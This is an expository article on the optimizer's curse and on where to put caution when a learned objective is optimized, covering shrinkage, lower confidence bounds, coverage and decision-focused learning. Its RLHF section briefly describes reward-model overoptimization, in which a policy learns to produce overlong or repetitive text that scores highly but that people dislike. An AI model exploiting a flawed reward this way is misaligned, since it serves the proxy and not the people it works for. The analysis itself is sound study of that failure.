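# Where to put conservatism when a learned objective will be optimized: in the estimate or in the decision

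## Why optimizing an estimate leads to disappointment

A learned objective is a function that someone fits to data and then maximizes or minimizes as if it were the true goal. For example, a refugee resettlement agency can model how likely each new arrival is to find work in each city, then compute the assignment with the highest predicted employment. An online shop can show different versions of a page to random groups of visitors and keep the one with the highest average sales. Companies that build chatbots fit a function that predicts how much people would like a response, then train the chatbot to score highly on it. In all three cases, data go into an estimate, the estimate goes into an optimizer, and the optimizer returns a decision.

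The estimation stage is the step in which people fit the objective to data. The decision stage is the step in which an optimizer uses the fitted objective to choose an option, or a rule for choosing options. Write $f(x)$ for the true value of option $x$ and $\hat f(x)$ for its estimated value. The simplest way to join the two stages is plug-in optimization, which takes the estimate as it stands and picks

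$$\hat x = \arg\max_x \hat f(x).$$

An option can have a high estimated value because it is good or because its estimate errs upward, so choosing the highest estimate favors overestimated options as well as good ones. People add caution, or conservatism, to counter this. At the estimation stage, the agency could lower its predictions for cities where few refugees have settled so far. At the decision stage, it could leave the predictions alone and refuse to move more than a tenth of the arrivals away from where caseworkers would have sent them. Two such measures are mathematically equivalent in some settings but lead to different decisions in others.

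Two quantities describe how a decision turned out:

$$\text{disappointment} = \hat f(\hat x) - f(\hat x), \qquad \text{regret} = \max_x f(x) - f(\hat x).$$

Disappointment is how far the outcome falls short of its forecast, while regret is how far it falls short of the best available option. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies randomized comparisons like those online shops run, distinguishes disappointment from another gap, the winning estimate minus the value of the truly best option. Disappointment equals this gap plus regret. The distinction between disappointment and regret matters because some corrections make the forecast more accurate without improving the decision.

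### The optimizer's curse

An estimate is unbiased if its errors average to zero over repeated samples. In *The optimizer's curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that even when every option has an unbiased estimate, the chosen option is on average worse than its estimate. This result, now known as the optimizer's curse, is caused by the act of selection.

In their simplest case, which Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, three options are all truly worth 0. An analyst estimates each one with independent noise from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). Each estimate is right on average, but the analyst picks the highest of the three, which averages about 0.85. Since the chosen option is still worth 0, the expected disappointment is also about 0.85.

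The gap grows with the number of options, though more and more slowly:

| Number of equally good options | Expected disappointment, in standard deviations of the noise |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 1.03 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |

The expected disappointment also grows in direct proportion to the noise. If the estimates have standard deviation $\sigma$, it equals $\sigma m_N$, where $m_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal draws. This expected maximum never exceeds $\sqrt{2\ln N}$, and for a million options the disappointment is a little under five standard deviations. Halving a long list of options therefore barely reduces the disappointment, far less than halving the noise would.

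Disappointment is greatest when the true values are equal. When one option really is better, the optimizer more often picks it because of its true value rather than noise in its estimate. Smith and Winkler moved the three true values apart, to $-\Delta$, 0 and $\Delta$, and kept the noise at 1. At $\Delta = 1$ the expected disappointment is still 0.54, and the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time. At $\Delta = 2$ the disappointment falls to 0.21 and the success rate rises to 92%. These figures come from Smith and Winkler (2007), *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*. Their original figures for this case, including a disappointment of 0.22 at $\Delta = 1$, were too optimistic because of a faulty simulation.

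Average disappointment is smaller when the options share the same errors. Suppose two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the analyst picks an option whose estimate is too high. If the errors always coincide, both estimates are too high half the time and too low half the time, so the average disappointment is zero because the shared error doesn't affect which option the analyst picks.

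The general proof takes two steps. Let $i$ be the option with the highest estimate and $j$ the option with the highest true value. Writing $\hat v$ for estimates and $v$ for true values,

$$\hat v_i - v_i \;\ge\; \hat v_i - v_j \;\ge\; \hat v_j - v_j.$$

The left inequality holds because $j$ is truly the best, and the right one because $i$ has the highest estimate. The estimate of $j$ is unbiased, so the right-hand term averages to zero over the noise, and the expected disappointment, on the left, is at least zero. The argument doesn't require normal distributions or independent errors. It also bounds the regret, which is the left term minus the middle term. Since the middle term is at least zero on average, the expected regret cannot exceed the expected disappointment when the estimates are unbiased.

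Regret can be much smaller than disappointment, though. In the case with three worthless options, the regret is zero because there was nothing better to pick. Subtracting 0.85 from every estimate would make the forecast correct on average but change no decision. In a case with unequal noise, option A is worth 1 and the analyst knows this exactly, while option B is worth 0 and its estimate has a standard deviation of 2. About 31% of the time, the estimate of B exceeds 1, so the analyst picks B, expects about 2.3 on average, and gets 0. The expected disappointment is 0.70 and the expected regret is 0.31. Here caution can improve the decision, provided it lowers B's estimate by more than A's. Smith and Winkler's remedy, a Bayesian adjustment that pulls each estimate towards a prior value, does this when the noise differs between options.

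Economists already knew a closely related effect, the winner's curse, from auctions. When several bidders estimate the worth of the same object, the one with the highest estimate tends to win and to overpay. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) relays figures from a review of that literature. In the 1969 sale of oil leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled \$900 million and the second-highest bids \$370 million. Noisy estimates would produce such a gap, but the gap alone does not show that the winners lost money. Classroom auctions provide cleaner evidence because the experimenter knows the true value. For a jar worth \$8.00, the average winning bid was \$10.01. Profits also depended on the number of bidders, with groups of three or four earning part of the profit that theory predicted and groups of six or seven losing money.

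The optimizer's curse also affects decisions that vary continuously, such as the weights of a portfolio. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2023) studies such decisions when the analyst chooses them by minimizing the average cost over a sample. By Jensen's inequality, the minimum sample cost is, on average over samples, no higher than the minimum true cost, so the chosen decision's cost in the sample tends to be lower than its true cost. The same phenomenon in machine learning is called overfitting, where a model that minimizes its error on the training data does worse on new data.

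### Noise, misspecification and poor coverage

The examples so far contain only sampling noise, which is error due to chance in which data were collected. Sampling noise shrinks as the data grow, and it can be detected with fresh data. If an analyst chooses an option using one half of the sample and evaluates it on the other half, the second estimate is unbiased, because the accidents that favored the winner do not recur. Much of the standard advice about the curse relies on these two properties. Two other sources of error lack them, which makes the curse considerably harder to deal with.

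One cause is misspecification, where the class of models does not contain the truth. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives an example with no noise and infinite data. The decision is a dose $t$ between 0 and 1. The true outcome rises linearly from 0 at dose 0 to a peak of $y_{\max}$ at dose $t_0$, then falls linearly back to 0 at dose 1. Fitting a line through the origin by least squares gives a slope of $(1+t_0)\,y_{\max}/2$. The line slopes upward, so the optimizer picks $t = 1$, which ties with $t = 0$ for the worst true outcome.

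If the peak is at $t_0 = 0.99$ and $y_{\max} = 1$, the line predicts 0.995 at the chosen dose, but the true outcome is 0. Disappointment and regret are both about as large as they can be. Yet the line accounts for 96% of the variation in outcomes, so it would pass any ordinary test of predictive accuracy. Refitting it on more data, or on a fresh half of the sample, would produce the same line.

The other source is poor coverage, where the data contain few or no cases like those the optimizer will favor. Bastani and colleagues' example has two cities, A and B, and a refugee characteristic $x$ that averages zero. The true outcome is $bx$ in both cities, with $b$ positive, so the assignment makes no difference. But nearly all past refugees went to B, so the analyst cannot tell from the data whether $x$ helps everywhere or only in B. The analyst uses ridge regression, a standard form of regularization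 that penalizes large coefficients, and it attributes half of $b$ to $x$ in general and half to $x$ in city B.

Predictions for city B stay accurate, and almost all the test cases are in B too. For city A, the fitted model gives $bx/2$ when the truth is $bx$. That is an overestimate for people with negative $x$, so the optimizer sends them to A and reports a nonexistent gain averaging about $0.2b$ per refugee over the whole population. The model class contains the truth this time, so the error in the reported gain vanishes as data accumulate, but it can remain large and stable at sample sizes where prediction error is already tiny.

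Ridge regression, as used in this example, puts conservatism in the estimate. It made the coefficients smaller and steadier, but it also made the predictions too optimistic for exactly the people whom the optimizer then moved. Shrinking a model's coefficients does not always lower its estimate of an option's value. Whether it does depends on how the model represents that option.

Bastani and colleagues then simulated refugee matching in the United States, with 43 locations and realistic proportions of arrivals. They made sure that no feasible assignment could raise expected employment. Standard methods nonetheless produced estimated gains of around 60%. Published studies of real refugee data had reported gains of 22% to 75% using the same kind of evaluation. The simulation shows that the method alone can produce an estimated gain of that size, though it does not show that the published gains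 were false, and one of the teams has since produced estimates that avoid the problem. The method is also common. Of 55 articles in *Management Science* that fitted a model, optimized a decision and reported the improvement, 53 measured the improvement using a model's own predictions, and 35 of those used the same model they had optimized.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that turned language models into usable chatbots, has the same structure. People fit an objective to data and then apply a powerful optimizer to it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes RLHF as now one component of post-training, the set of procedures that make a language model useful after it has learned to predict text. For tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer, developers now also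 train models on the result of the check. They still use RLHF for qualities that people can recognize but cannot easily define, such as tone and helpfulness.

The process starts from a model that already follows instructions. In reinforcement learning, this model is a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. Developers use it as the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, to measure how far training has moved the model. They sample pairs of responses from the reference policy and ask people which they prefer.

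Next comes the estimation stage. Developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which every response has a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and the chance that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}.$$

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen, and a response that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance of being chosen. The developers then train the learned objective, a reward model $\hat r$, to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The reward model is typically a language model that outputs a single number. Comparisons provide information only about differences between scores, so adding a constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt changes neither the fit nor the resulting policy. Lowering all the scores for a prompt by the same amount therefore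 does not make the reward model more cautious.

At the decision stage, the developers adjust the policy to earn high scores without straying too far from where it began. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state the usual objective as expected reward minus $\beta$ times KL:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

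KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the responses that the new policy produces. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the new policy concentrates on responses that the reference policy seldom gave. The coefficient $\beta$ controls how heavily this divergence is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. The KL penalty is thus a form of conservatism at the decision stage, and it is standard in RLHF.

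The problem has an exact solution. For each prompt, define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting this into the objective turns it into $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy and the second is largest, at zero, when $\pi = \pi^*$. So the best policy is the reference policy reweighted by $e^{\hat r/\beta}$: every additional $\beta$ points of reward multiply a response's odds by $e$, about 2.7. A very large $\beta$ leaves the model where it started. As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, all the probability moves to the highest-scoring response that the reference policy can produce, which is plug-in optimization.

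All three sources of error occur here. The number of comparisons is finite and people answer inconsistently, which causes sampling noise. The usual model is also misspecified, because it assumes that all annotators share one scale of quality when they differ in values and expertise, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Finally, the comparisons come from the reference policy, while the scores that matter after training belong to responses the new policy prefers, some of which were rare or absent in the data. Good accuracy on held-out comparisons is weak evidence of accuracy on those responses. According to Liu and colleagues, they tend to include repetitive, overlong or stylistically exaggerated text that the reward model rates highly and people do not. When the learned reward keeps rising while true quality falls,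 researchers call this overoptimization.

Misspecification and poor coverage reinforce each other. A reward model that cannot match human judgment everywhere will fit best where the comparisons are dense, and training moves the policy away from there. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) finds that standard RLHF may therefore miss the optimal policy even with unlimited data. Developers can collect new comparisons from the updated policy, but *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) describes how these corrections can lag behind the policy. The learned reward is true utility plus an error, and training pushes the policy towards both. By the time new data have corrected one overestimate, the policy may have moved to another region where nobody has checked the scores.

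*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a model has three possible responses to a prompt, with reference probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 and true acceptability of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model ranks the first two correctly, so it looks accurate on nearly everything the reference policy produces, but a spurious feature gives the rare third response the highest score. By the formula above, the third response starts with odds of 1 to 24.5 against the first and becomes more likely than the first once its reward is higher by about $3.2\beta$. A larger $\beta$ prevents this, but it also limits how much the first response gains on the second, even though that gain is correct. The penalty depends only on how far the probabilities move, so it would restrain the third response just as strongly if its high score were correct.

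## Conservative estimates: shrinkage and lower confidence bounds

An analyst can build caution into the estimates by adjusting each one and then choosing the option with the highest adjusted estimate. Most of the theory concerns two adjustments. Shrinkage pulls each estimate towards a prior value, which is what the analyst would expect of such an option without the data, and pulls noisier estimates harder. A lower confidence bound subtracts a margin that grows with the noise, so that the true value is probably above the bound.

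### Bayesian shrinkage

Suppose the true values of the options follow a normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance $\tau^2$. This is the prior. Each estimate $\hat v_i$ equals the true value $v_i$ plus independent normal noise with variance $\sigma_i^2$. Bayes' rule combines the two into a posterior distribution for $v_i$, with mean

$$\mathbb{E}[v_i \mid \hat v_i] = m + w_i(\hat v_i - m), \qquad w_i = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma_i^2}.$$

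The weight $w_i$ is close to 1 for a precise estimate and close to 0 for a very noisy one. When the noise variance equals the prior variance, the posterior mean lies halfway between the estimate and the prior mean.

Smith and Winkler, who call this adjustment "disciplined skepticism", recommend choosing the option with the highest posterior mean and using that mean as the forecast. If the prior is right, the expected disappointment is then zero. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short proof. The data determine which option the analyst picks, and given the data, the expected true value of that option is its posterior mean, which is also the forecast. The difference between the forecast and the true value therefore averages zero for every possible dataset, and so zero overall.

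For example, suppose three options have true values drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise in each estimate also has variance 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 1.20, but the option it belongs to is worth only 0.60 on average. Shrinkage halves every estimate, so the highest one also averages 0.60.

When all options share one prior and one noise level, shrinkage gives every estimate the same weight. The posterior mean then rises with the estimate, so the ranking stays the same and the same option wins. Shrinkage therefore corrects the forecast of that option's value without changing the regret.

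Unequal noise can change the choice. Let the prior have mean 0 and variance 1, and compare two options:

| Option | Estimate | Noise variance | Weight | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| B | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.8 |

Plug-in optimization picks A and forecasts 2.0, while shrinkage picks B and forecasts 0.8. Across cases with these same two estimates, picking B yields 0.3 more on average, although A is still the better option about 39% of the time.

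Shrinkage can also raise an estimate. If the prior mean were 2 instead of 0, B would rise from 1.2 to about 1.5 and A would stay at 2.0, so the analyst would pick A. The noisy option wins because the analyst expects options to be good when little is known about them. Shrinkage is cautious only if the prior mean is low compared with the estimates the optimizer would otherwise favor.

### Lower confidence bounds

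A lower confidence bound needs no prior. The standard setting for it is a bandit with fixed data. A bandit is a set of $A$ options, or arms, each of which pays a random reward with an unknown mean $r_a$. Someone has already tried the arms $N$ times in total and arm $a$ $N_a$ times. The analyst must pick one arm from these records, with no chance to try any more. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, take the average recorded reward $\bar r_a$, subtract the penalty

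$$b_a = \sqrt{\frac{2\log(4A/\delta)}{N_a}},$$

and pick the arm $\hat a$ with the highest $\bar r_a - b_a$. Here $\delta$ is the probability of failure that the analyst will accept. If the noise is normal with standard deviation 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta/2$ every true mean lies within $b_a$ of its recorded average.

When all these intervals hold, the chosen arm cannot be much worse than any arm the data describe well. Let $c$ be any arm that the analyst might have chosen instead, the comparator. Then

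$$r_c \;\le\; (\bar r_c - b_c) + 2b_c \;\le\; (\bar r_{\hat a} - b_{\hat a}) + 2b_c \;\le\; r_{\hat a} + 2b_c.$$

The outer inequalities hold because the intervals contain the true values, and the middle one holds because $\hat a$ has the highest lower bound. So the analyst loses at most $2b_c$ by not choosing $c$. This bound depends only on the uncertainty about the comparator $c$. The same argument for plug-in optimization gives a bound of $b_c + b_{\hat a}$, which also includes the uncertainty about the chosen arm, and maximizing raw averages favors arms with large uncertainty.

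Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, regard this inequality as folklore and point out that it holds for data-driven optimization problems of any structure. It bounds the regret by twice the uncertainty about the best arm when that arm is the comparator. A slightly worse arm with far more data can give a tighter bound, and the regret is at most the smallest value of $(\max_a r_a - r_c) + 2b_c$ over all arms $c$.

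*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with a bandit whose best arm always pays 1/2. Every other arm pays 1 with probability 1/4 and otherwise pays nothing. Suppose the records contain 1,000 trials of the best arm and one trial of each of 20 others. The probability that at least one of the 20 paid out on its only trial is 99.7%. That arm then has an average of 1, so plug-in optimization picks it and loses 1/4 in expected reward. The paper's penalty, suited to rewards between 0 and 1, is slightly smaller than the one above. At $\delta = 0.05$ it is about 0.06 for the best arm and 1.8 for the others. Subtracting it gives lower bounds of 0.44 for the best arm and at most −0.8 for the rest, so the analyst picks the best arm.

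Plug-in optimization can fail even with a large dataset. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that for any number of records from 500 up, there is a bandit in which the best arm supplies more than 90% of the records on average and the plug-in choice still has an expected regret of nearly 0.3. They make the bad arms rarer as the dataset grows, so some still have only a handful of trials.

### The coverage coefficient

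How much data the comparator has depends on how people collected the data. Let $\mu(a)$ be the probability that a record concerns arm $a$. The coverage coefficient of the best arm $a^*$ is

$$C^* = \frac{1}{\mu(a^*)}.$$

The coefficient equals 1 if every record concerns the best arm and 100 if one record in a hundred does. For a general policy $\pi$, Rashidinejad and colleagues compare how often $\pi$ would visit each situation-action pair with how often the pair appears in the data, and define the coefficient as the largest such ratio. The coefficient is infinite if $\pi$ relies on a pair that is absent from the data.

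The best arm has about $N/C^*$ records, and at least half that many with high probability once $N \ge 8C^*\log(2/\delta)$. Putting $N/(2C^*)$ records into the bound $2b_{a^*}$ gives the theorem that Chen and colleagues state: with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{regret} \;\le\; 4\sqrt{\frac{C^*\log(4A/\delta)}{N}}.$$

The number of arms appears only inside the logarithm, so thousands of bad, barely tried arms do little harm. The best arm's share of the records matters much more. For the same guarantee, the analyst needs 50 times as many records when that share is 1% as when it is 50%. The analyst can use the rule without knowing $C^*$.

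If nobody tried the best arm, the theorem gives no guarantee about regret. The inequality for a general comparator still applies, so the analyst does nearly as well as the best arm the data cover. This is a weaker aim than finding the best arm overall.

### When the prior is right

Both adjustments penalize noise, and an analyst might combine them by computing a posterior and then subtracting a margin for the remaining uncertainty. If the prior is right and the aim is the highest average value, the margin cannot improve the choice and may make it worse. Given the data, each option's expected value is its posterior mean, so no rule can do better on average than picking the option with the highest posterior mean.

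Suppose we add an option C, known to be worth exactly 0.3, to A and B from the table. The posterior for B has mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.58. Subtracting one standard deviation puts B at 0.22, below C, so the analyst chooses C and gives up 0.5 on average to avoid a 19% chance of getting less than 0.3. Someone who could not survive a bad result might accept that trade, but the reason would be risk aversion, since the posterior mean has already corrected the overestimate.

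Petrik, Tennenholtz and Ghavamzadeh (2023), in *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits*, find much the same under a stricter measure, the level that regret stays below with, say, 90% posterior probability. In their central example, one arm is worth exactly 0 and the others have independent posteriors with standard deviation $\sigma$ and mean $\beta\sigma$, where $\beta$ is the number of standard deviations that the rule subtracts. All the lower bounds are then 0. If the tie goes to the known arm, the analyst gives up $\beta\sigma$ on average. Once $\beta$ is large enough, the stricter measure of regret is also higher than it would be for picking the arm with the highest posterior mean, because an uncertain arm that was passed over may turn out to be excellent.

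In simulations with 5 to 100 arms, Petrik and colleagues tried to tune the penalty but found no size at which the lower-bound rule beat choosing the arm with the highest posterior mean. Their own method, which randomizes among several arms, did better than both. Caution can therefore help under their measure when it takes the form of hedging in the decision. They also note that lower bounds are the right tool for a different goal, maximizing the level that the reward itself will exceed with high probability.

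A lower bound is also useful for reporting. *Policy Learning with Confidence* (2025) studies a rule that picks, from a menu of policies, the one with the highest estimated welfare minus a multiple of its standard error, and reports that penalized figure. The true welfare of the chosen policy is at least the reported figure, up to an approximation error, with a probability that the analyst sets. A posterior mean guarantees only that overestimates and underestimates balance out over many decisions. An agency that must commit to a budget may therefore prefer the lower bound for its forecast, even if it chooses the policy by posterior mean.

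The case against a penalty is stronger if the decision-maker can learn after the choice. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) set up a bandit with two arms and records of only one, which pays out half the time. They trained several reward models and measured uncertainty by how much the models disagreed. The disagreement was about ten times larger for the unseen arm, so a large enough penalty made the agent choose the known arm in all 100 rounds of the test. An agent without the penalty tried the unseen arm for a few rounds and then settled on whichever arm looked better. It did slightly worse than the cautious agent when the unseen arm was bad and much better when it was good. That advantage depends on being able to switch back, so it doesn't apply to an analyst who must commit to one choice.

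### When the prior or the model is wrong

Shrinkage provably removes disappointment on average when the true values are drawn from the analyst's own prior. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* notes that this guarantee fails if the values come from another distribution. As the prior becomes very wide, every weight approaches 1 and shrinkage reduces to plug-in optimization.

In Smith and Winkler's simplest case, all three options are worth 0 and the estimates have noise of standard deviation 1. An analyst whose prior has mean 0 and variance 1 halves each estimate, but still forecasts 0.42 on average for the chosen option. With ten options the average forecast rises to 0.77, because the analyst halves the estimates however many options there are. If the prior is too narrow, the chosen option turns out better than forecast on average.

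With equal noise these errors affect only the forecast, but with unequal noise they can change the decision. In the example with A and B, the choice returns to A if the analyst sets the prior variance above 3.25. In the bandit with 20 barely tried arms, suppose the analyst considers every payout rate between 0 and 1 equally likely. One success in one trial then gives a posterior mean of 2/3, above the 1/2 that the best arm pays, so the analyst makes the same mistake with shrinkage as with plug-in optimization. A prior centered on 1/4 with enough weight would have prevented this, but the analyst would need to know that untested arms tend to be poor.

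Smith and Winkler reduce the dependence on the prior with a hierarchical model, which also treats the prior mean as unknown and estimates it from all the options together. Each estimate then shrinks towards a blend of the analyst's initial guess and the average of the estimates. This works best with many comparable options. It helps less if the options with little data differ systematically from the others, because the average then comes mostly from options unlike them.

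A wrong prior also explains the refugee example from Bastani and colleagues, in which ridge regression split the effect $b$ of a characteristic $x$ equally between a general coefficient and one specific to city B, although the whole effect was general. Ridge regression is Bayesian shrinkage applied to coefficients (and some forms of regularization are equivalent to a worst-case decision). The equal split is the posterior mean under a prior in which the two coefficients are independent, with mean zero and the same variance $\tau^2$.

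A lower confidence bound would have helped here. The data give a precise estimate of the sum of the two coefficients but leave the general one with a posterior standard deviation of about $\tau/\sqrt2$, so every prediction for city A has a standard deviation of about $|x|\tau/\sqrt2$. If $b = \tau$, subtracting one standard deviation is enough to keep everyone in B and remove the fictitious gain. But the analyst would also have kept them in B if A had truly suited them better.

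Neither adjustment helps in the dose example, where a line through the origin is the wrong model. Let the fitted slope be $s$ with standard error $e$. A lower bound that subtracts $k$ standard errors equals $(s-ke)\,t$ at dose $t$, which is another line through the origin. If its slope is positive, the optimizer still picks the maximum dose, where the true outcome is 0. If the penalty is large enough to make the slope negative, the optimizer picks dose 0, where the outcome is also 0. If $s$ is instead shrunk towards zero, the optimizer still picks the maximum dose. More data only reduce $e$ and therefore the penalty. Standard errors measure how much the fitted line would vary between samples, but the error here comes from fitting a line when no line fits.

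The bound $2b_c$ holds only if the intervals contain the truth, so an analyst who doubts the model has to make them wider than sampling noise alone requires. Bandit theory gives no formula for the extra width. The estimates must also be bounded for a finite penalty to work, which matters for pessimistic reward models. In a small simulation in *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024), subtracting a confidence width did not prevent overoptimization, perhaps because the reward scores had no upper limit.

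### The minimax objection

Even with a correct model, theory does not always favor pessimism. Xiao and colleagues analyzed a family of rules that pick the arm with the highest

$$\bar r_i + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n_i}},$$

where $n_i$ is the number of records for arm $i$. A negative $\alpha$ gives a lower confidence bound, zero gives plug-in optimization, and a positive $\alpha$ gives an upper confidence bound, which rewards uncertainty. Optimism of this kind is standard when an agent can keep experimenting, since it directs trials to arms that might be good. With fixed data it seems reckless.

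Xiao and colleagues compared the rules by their worst-case expected regret over all bandits with the given record counts. A rule is minimax optimal if no other rule has a lower worst case, up to a constant factor. They proved that every rule's worst case is at least of order $1/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the count for the least-tried arm. They also proved that every $\alpha$ between $-\sqrt{2\log(k/\delta)}$ and $+\sqrt{2\log(k/\delta)}$, for $k$ arms and a suitable $\delta$, matches this bound up to a logarithmic factor. This range includes pessimistic, neutral and optimistic rules, so all three are equally good by this standard, up to that factor.

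Suppose a bandit has two arms, one tried 10,000 times and the other four times. An optimistic rule may pick the rarely tried arm when it is worse, and a pessimistic rule may reject it when it is better. Four trials are too few to tell which arm is better, so the two possible losses are of similar size. The pessimistic rule does worst when the best arm is also the least tried, and in that case its bound of $2b_{a^*}$ is no better than that of any other rule.

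The rules do differ on particular bandits. Pessimism does well when at least one good arm has plenty of data, whereas optimism does well when all the arms worse than some good arm have plenty of data, because the analyst can then rule them out. The second condition is harder to meet when there are many arms. Xiao and colleagues considered a case where a random subset of $m$ out of $k$ arms has unlimited data and the others have one record each. Their regret bound is then lower for pessimism than for optimism with probability at least $1 - m!(k-m)!/k!$, which is one half when one of two arms has unlimited data and 99.6% when five of ten do. In their simulations, pessimism and optimism each did better in half of the cases with two arms, and pessimism was the best of the three rules in a rapidly growing share of cases as they added arms.

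They also proved that no rule is nearly the best on every bandit. For any rule, there are bandits where another minimax optimal rule has far smaller regret, and the ratio between the two regrets grows without limit as the data accumulate. A preference for pessimism must therefore come from a view about which bandits matter most.

Xiao and colleagues state one such view as a weighted criterion. For each bandit, they divide the regret by the error that a good estimator of the best arm's value would make even if the best arm were known. The same regret therefore counts for more when the best arm has more data. In the worst case, pessimism's regret is at most of order $\sqrt{\log n}$ times this error, where $n$ is the total number of records. No such limit holds for optimism or plug-in optimization. Xiao and colleagues call the result a characterization of pessimism, and the criterion does favor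 pessimism, because it gives regret little weight in exactly the situations where pessimism does badly.

The coverage coefficient builds in a similar preference. Rashidinejad and colleagues take the worst case only over bandits in which the best arm supplies at least a fraction $1/C^*$ of the data on average. For $C^* \ge 2$, they prove that no rule can guarantee a regret below the order of $\sqrt{C^*/N}$. Lower confidence bounds achieve this rate up to a logarithmic factor, while plug-in optimization fails badly on the same bandits. The two papers do not contradict each other, because the fixed counts of Xiao and colleagues allow the best arm to be one that people rarely tried. Whether that is plausible depends on who collected the data. Experienced doctors probably gave good treatments often, while a company that has only sold one product has no evidence about the alternatives.

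When the people who collected the data chose the best arm more than half the time on average ($C^* < 2$), a simpler rule beats the lower bound. It ignores the rewards and picks the arm they tried most often. If the best arm makes up two thirds of 100 records on average, this rule picks the wrong arm less than 0.3% of the time, and its error shrinks exponentially with more data. The rule has no guarantee once $C^*$ exceeds 2. A lower confidence bound becomes this rule when its penalty is very large and becomes plug-in optimization when its penalty is zero. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no single way of setting the penalty is optimal on both sides of $C^* = 2$, so the right amount of pessimism depends on a property of the data that the analyst may not know.

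## Fitting the estimate to the decision it will serve

Shrinkage and lower confidence bounds both adjust an estimate for noise, and neither helped in the dose example, where the model itself was wrong. Decision-focused learning targets that kind of error by training a predictor to minimize the regret of the resulting decisions instead of its prediction error. A wrong model has to make errors somewhere, and a decision-focused loss moves them to where they do little harm to the decision.

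Decision-focused learning changes which errors the estimator is trained to avoid, but it is not in itself cautious. It subtracts no margin for uncertainty and does not inherently favor well-tested options, and the decision stage is still plug-in optimization.

### The SPO loss and its surrogate

Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, studied decisions with linear costs, such as choosing a route through a road network. Let $c$ be the vector of travel times on all the roads and $w$ a route, so that the route takes $c^\top w$ minutes. The driver doesn't know $c$ in advance, but a model can predict it from features such as the weather and the time of day. Given a prediction $\hat c$, a solver finds the route $w^*(\hat c)$ with the lowest predicted time. The aim here is to minimize a cost, so regret is the true cost of the chosen decision minus the lowest true cost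 available:

$$\ell_{\text{SPO}}(\hat c, c) = c^\top w^*(\hat c) - c^\top w^*(c).$$

This is the "smart predict-then-optimize" (SPO) loss. Ordinary regression minimizes the squared error $\|\hat c - c\|^2$ instead, whatever route the prediction leads to.

Suppose there are two routes, and A really takes 20 minutes and B 25.

| | Route A | Route B | Squared error | Route chosen | SPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
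| True time | 20 | 25 | | | |
| Close forecast | 23 | 22 | 18 | B | 5 |
| Distant forecast | 30 | 40 | 325 | A | 0 |

The close forecast is off by only three minutes on each route, but its errors go in opposite directions and make the slower route look faster. The distant forecast is far too high for both routes, but it still puts them in the right order.

A model that could predict every case exactly would be best under both losses. When the model is too simple, the best fit under one loss differs from the best fit under the other. Suppose traffic is light, normal or heavy equally often, and B is 2 minutes slower than A in light and normal traffic but 16 minutes faster in heavy traffic. The analyst codes traffic as 0, 1 and 2 and fits a straight line to B's advantage.

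| Traffic | True advantage of B (minutes) | Least-squares line | Decision-focused line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | −2 | −5 | −10 |
| Normal | −2 | 4 | −1 |
| Heavy | 16 | 13 | 8 |

The least-squares line has a total squared error of 54 and sends drivers along B in normal traffic, which takes them 2 minutes longer. The decision-focused line has a larger squared error, 129, but always selects the faster route. Least squares would also have done so with a separate prediction for each level of traffic.

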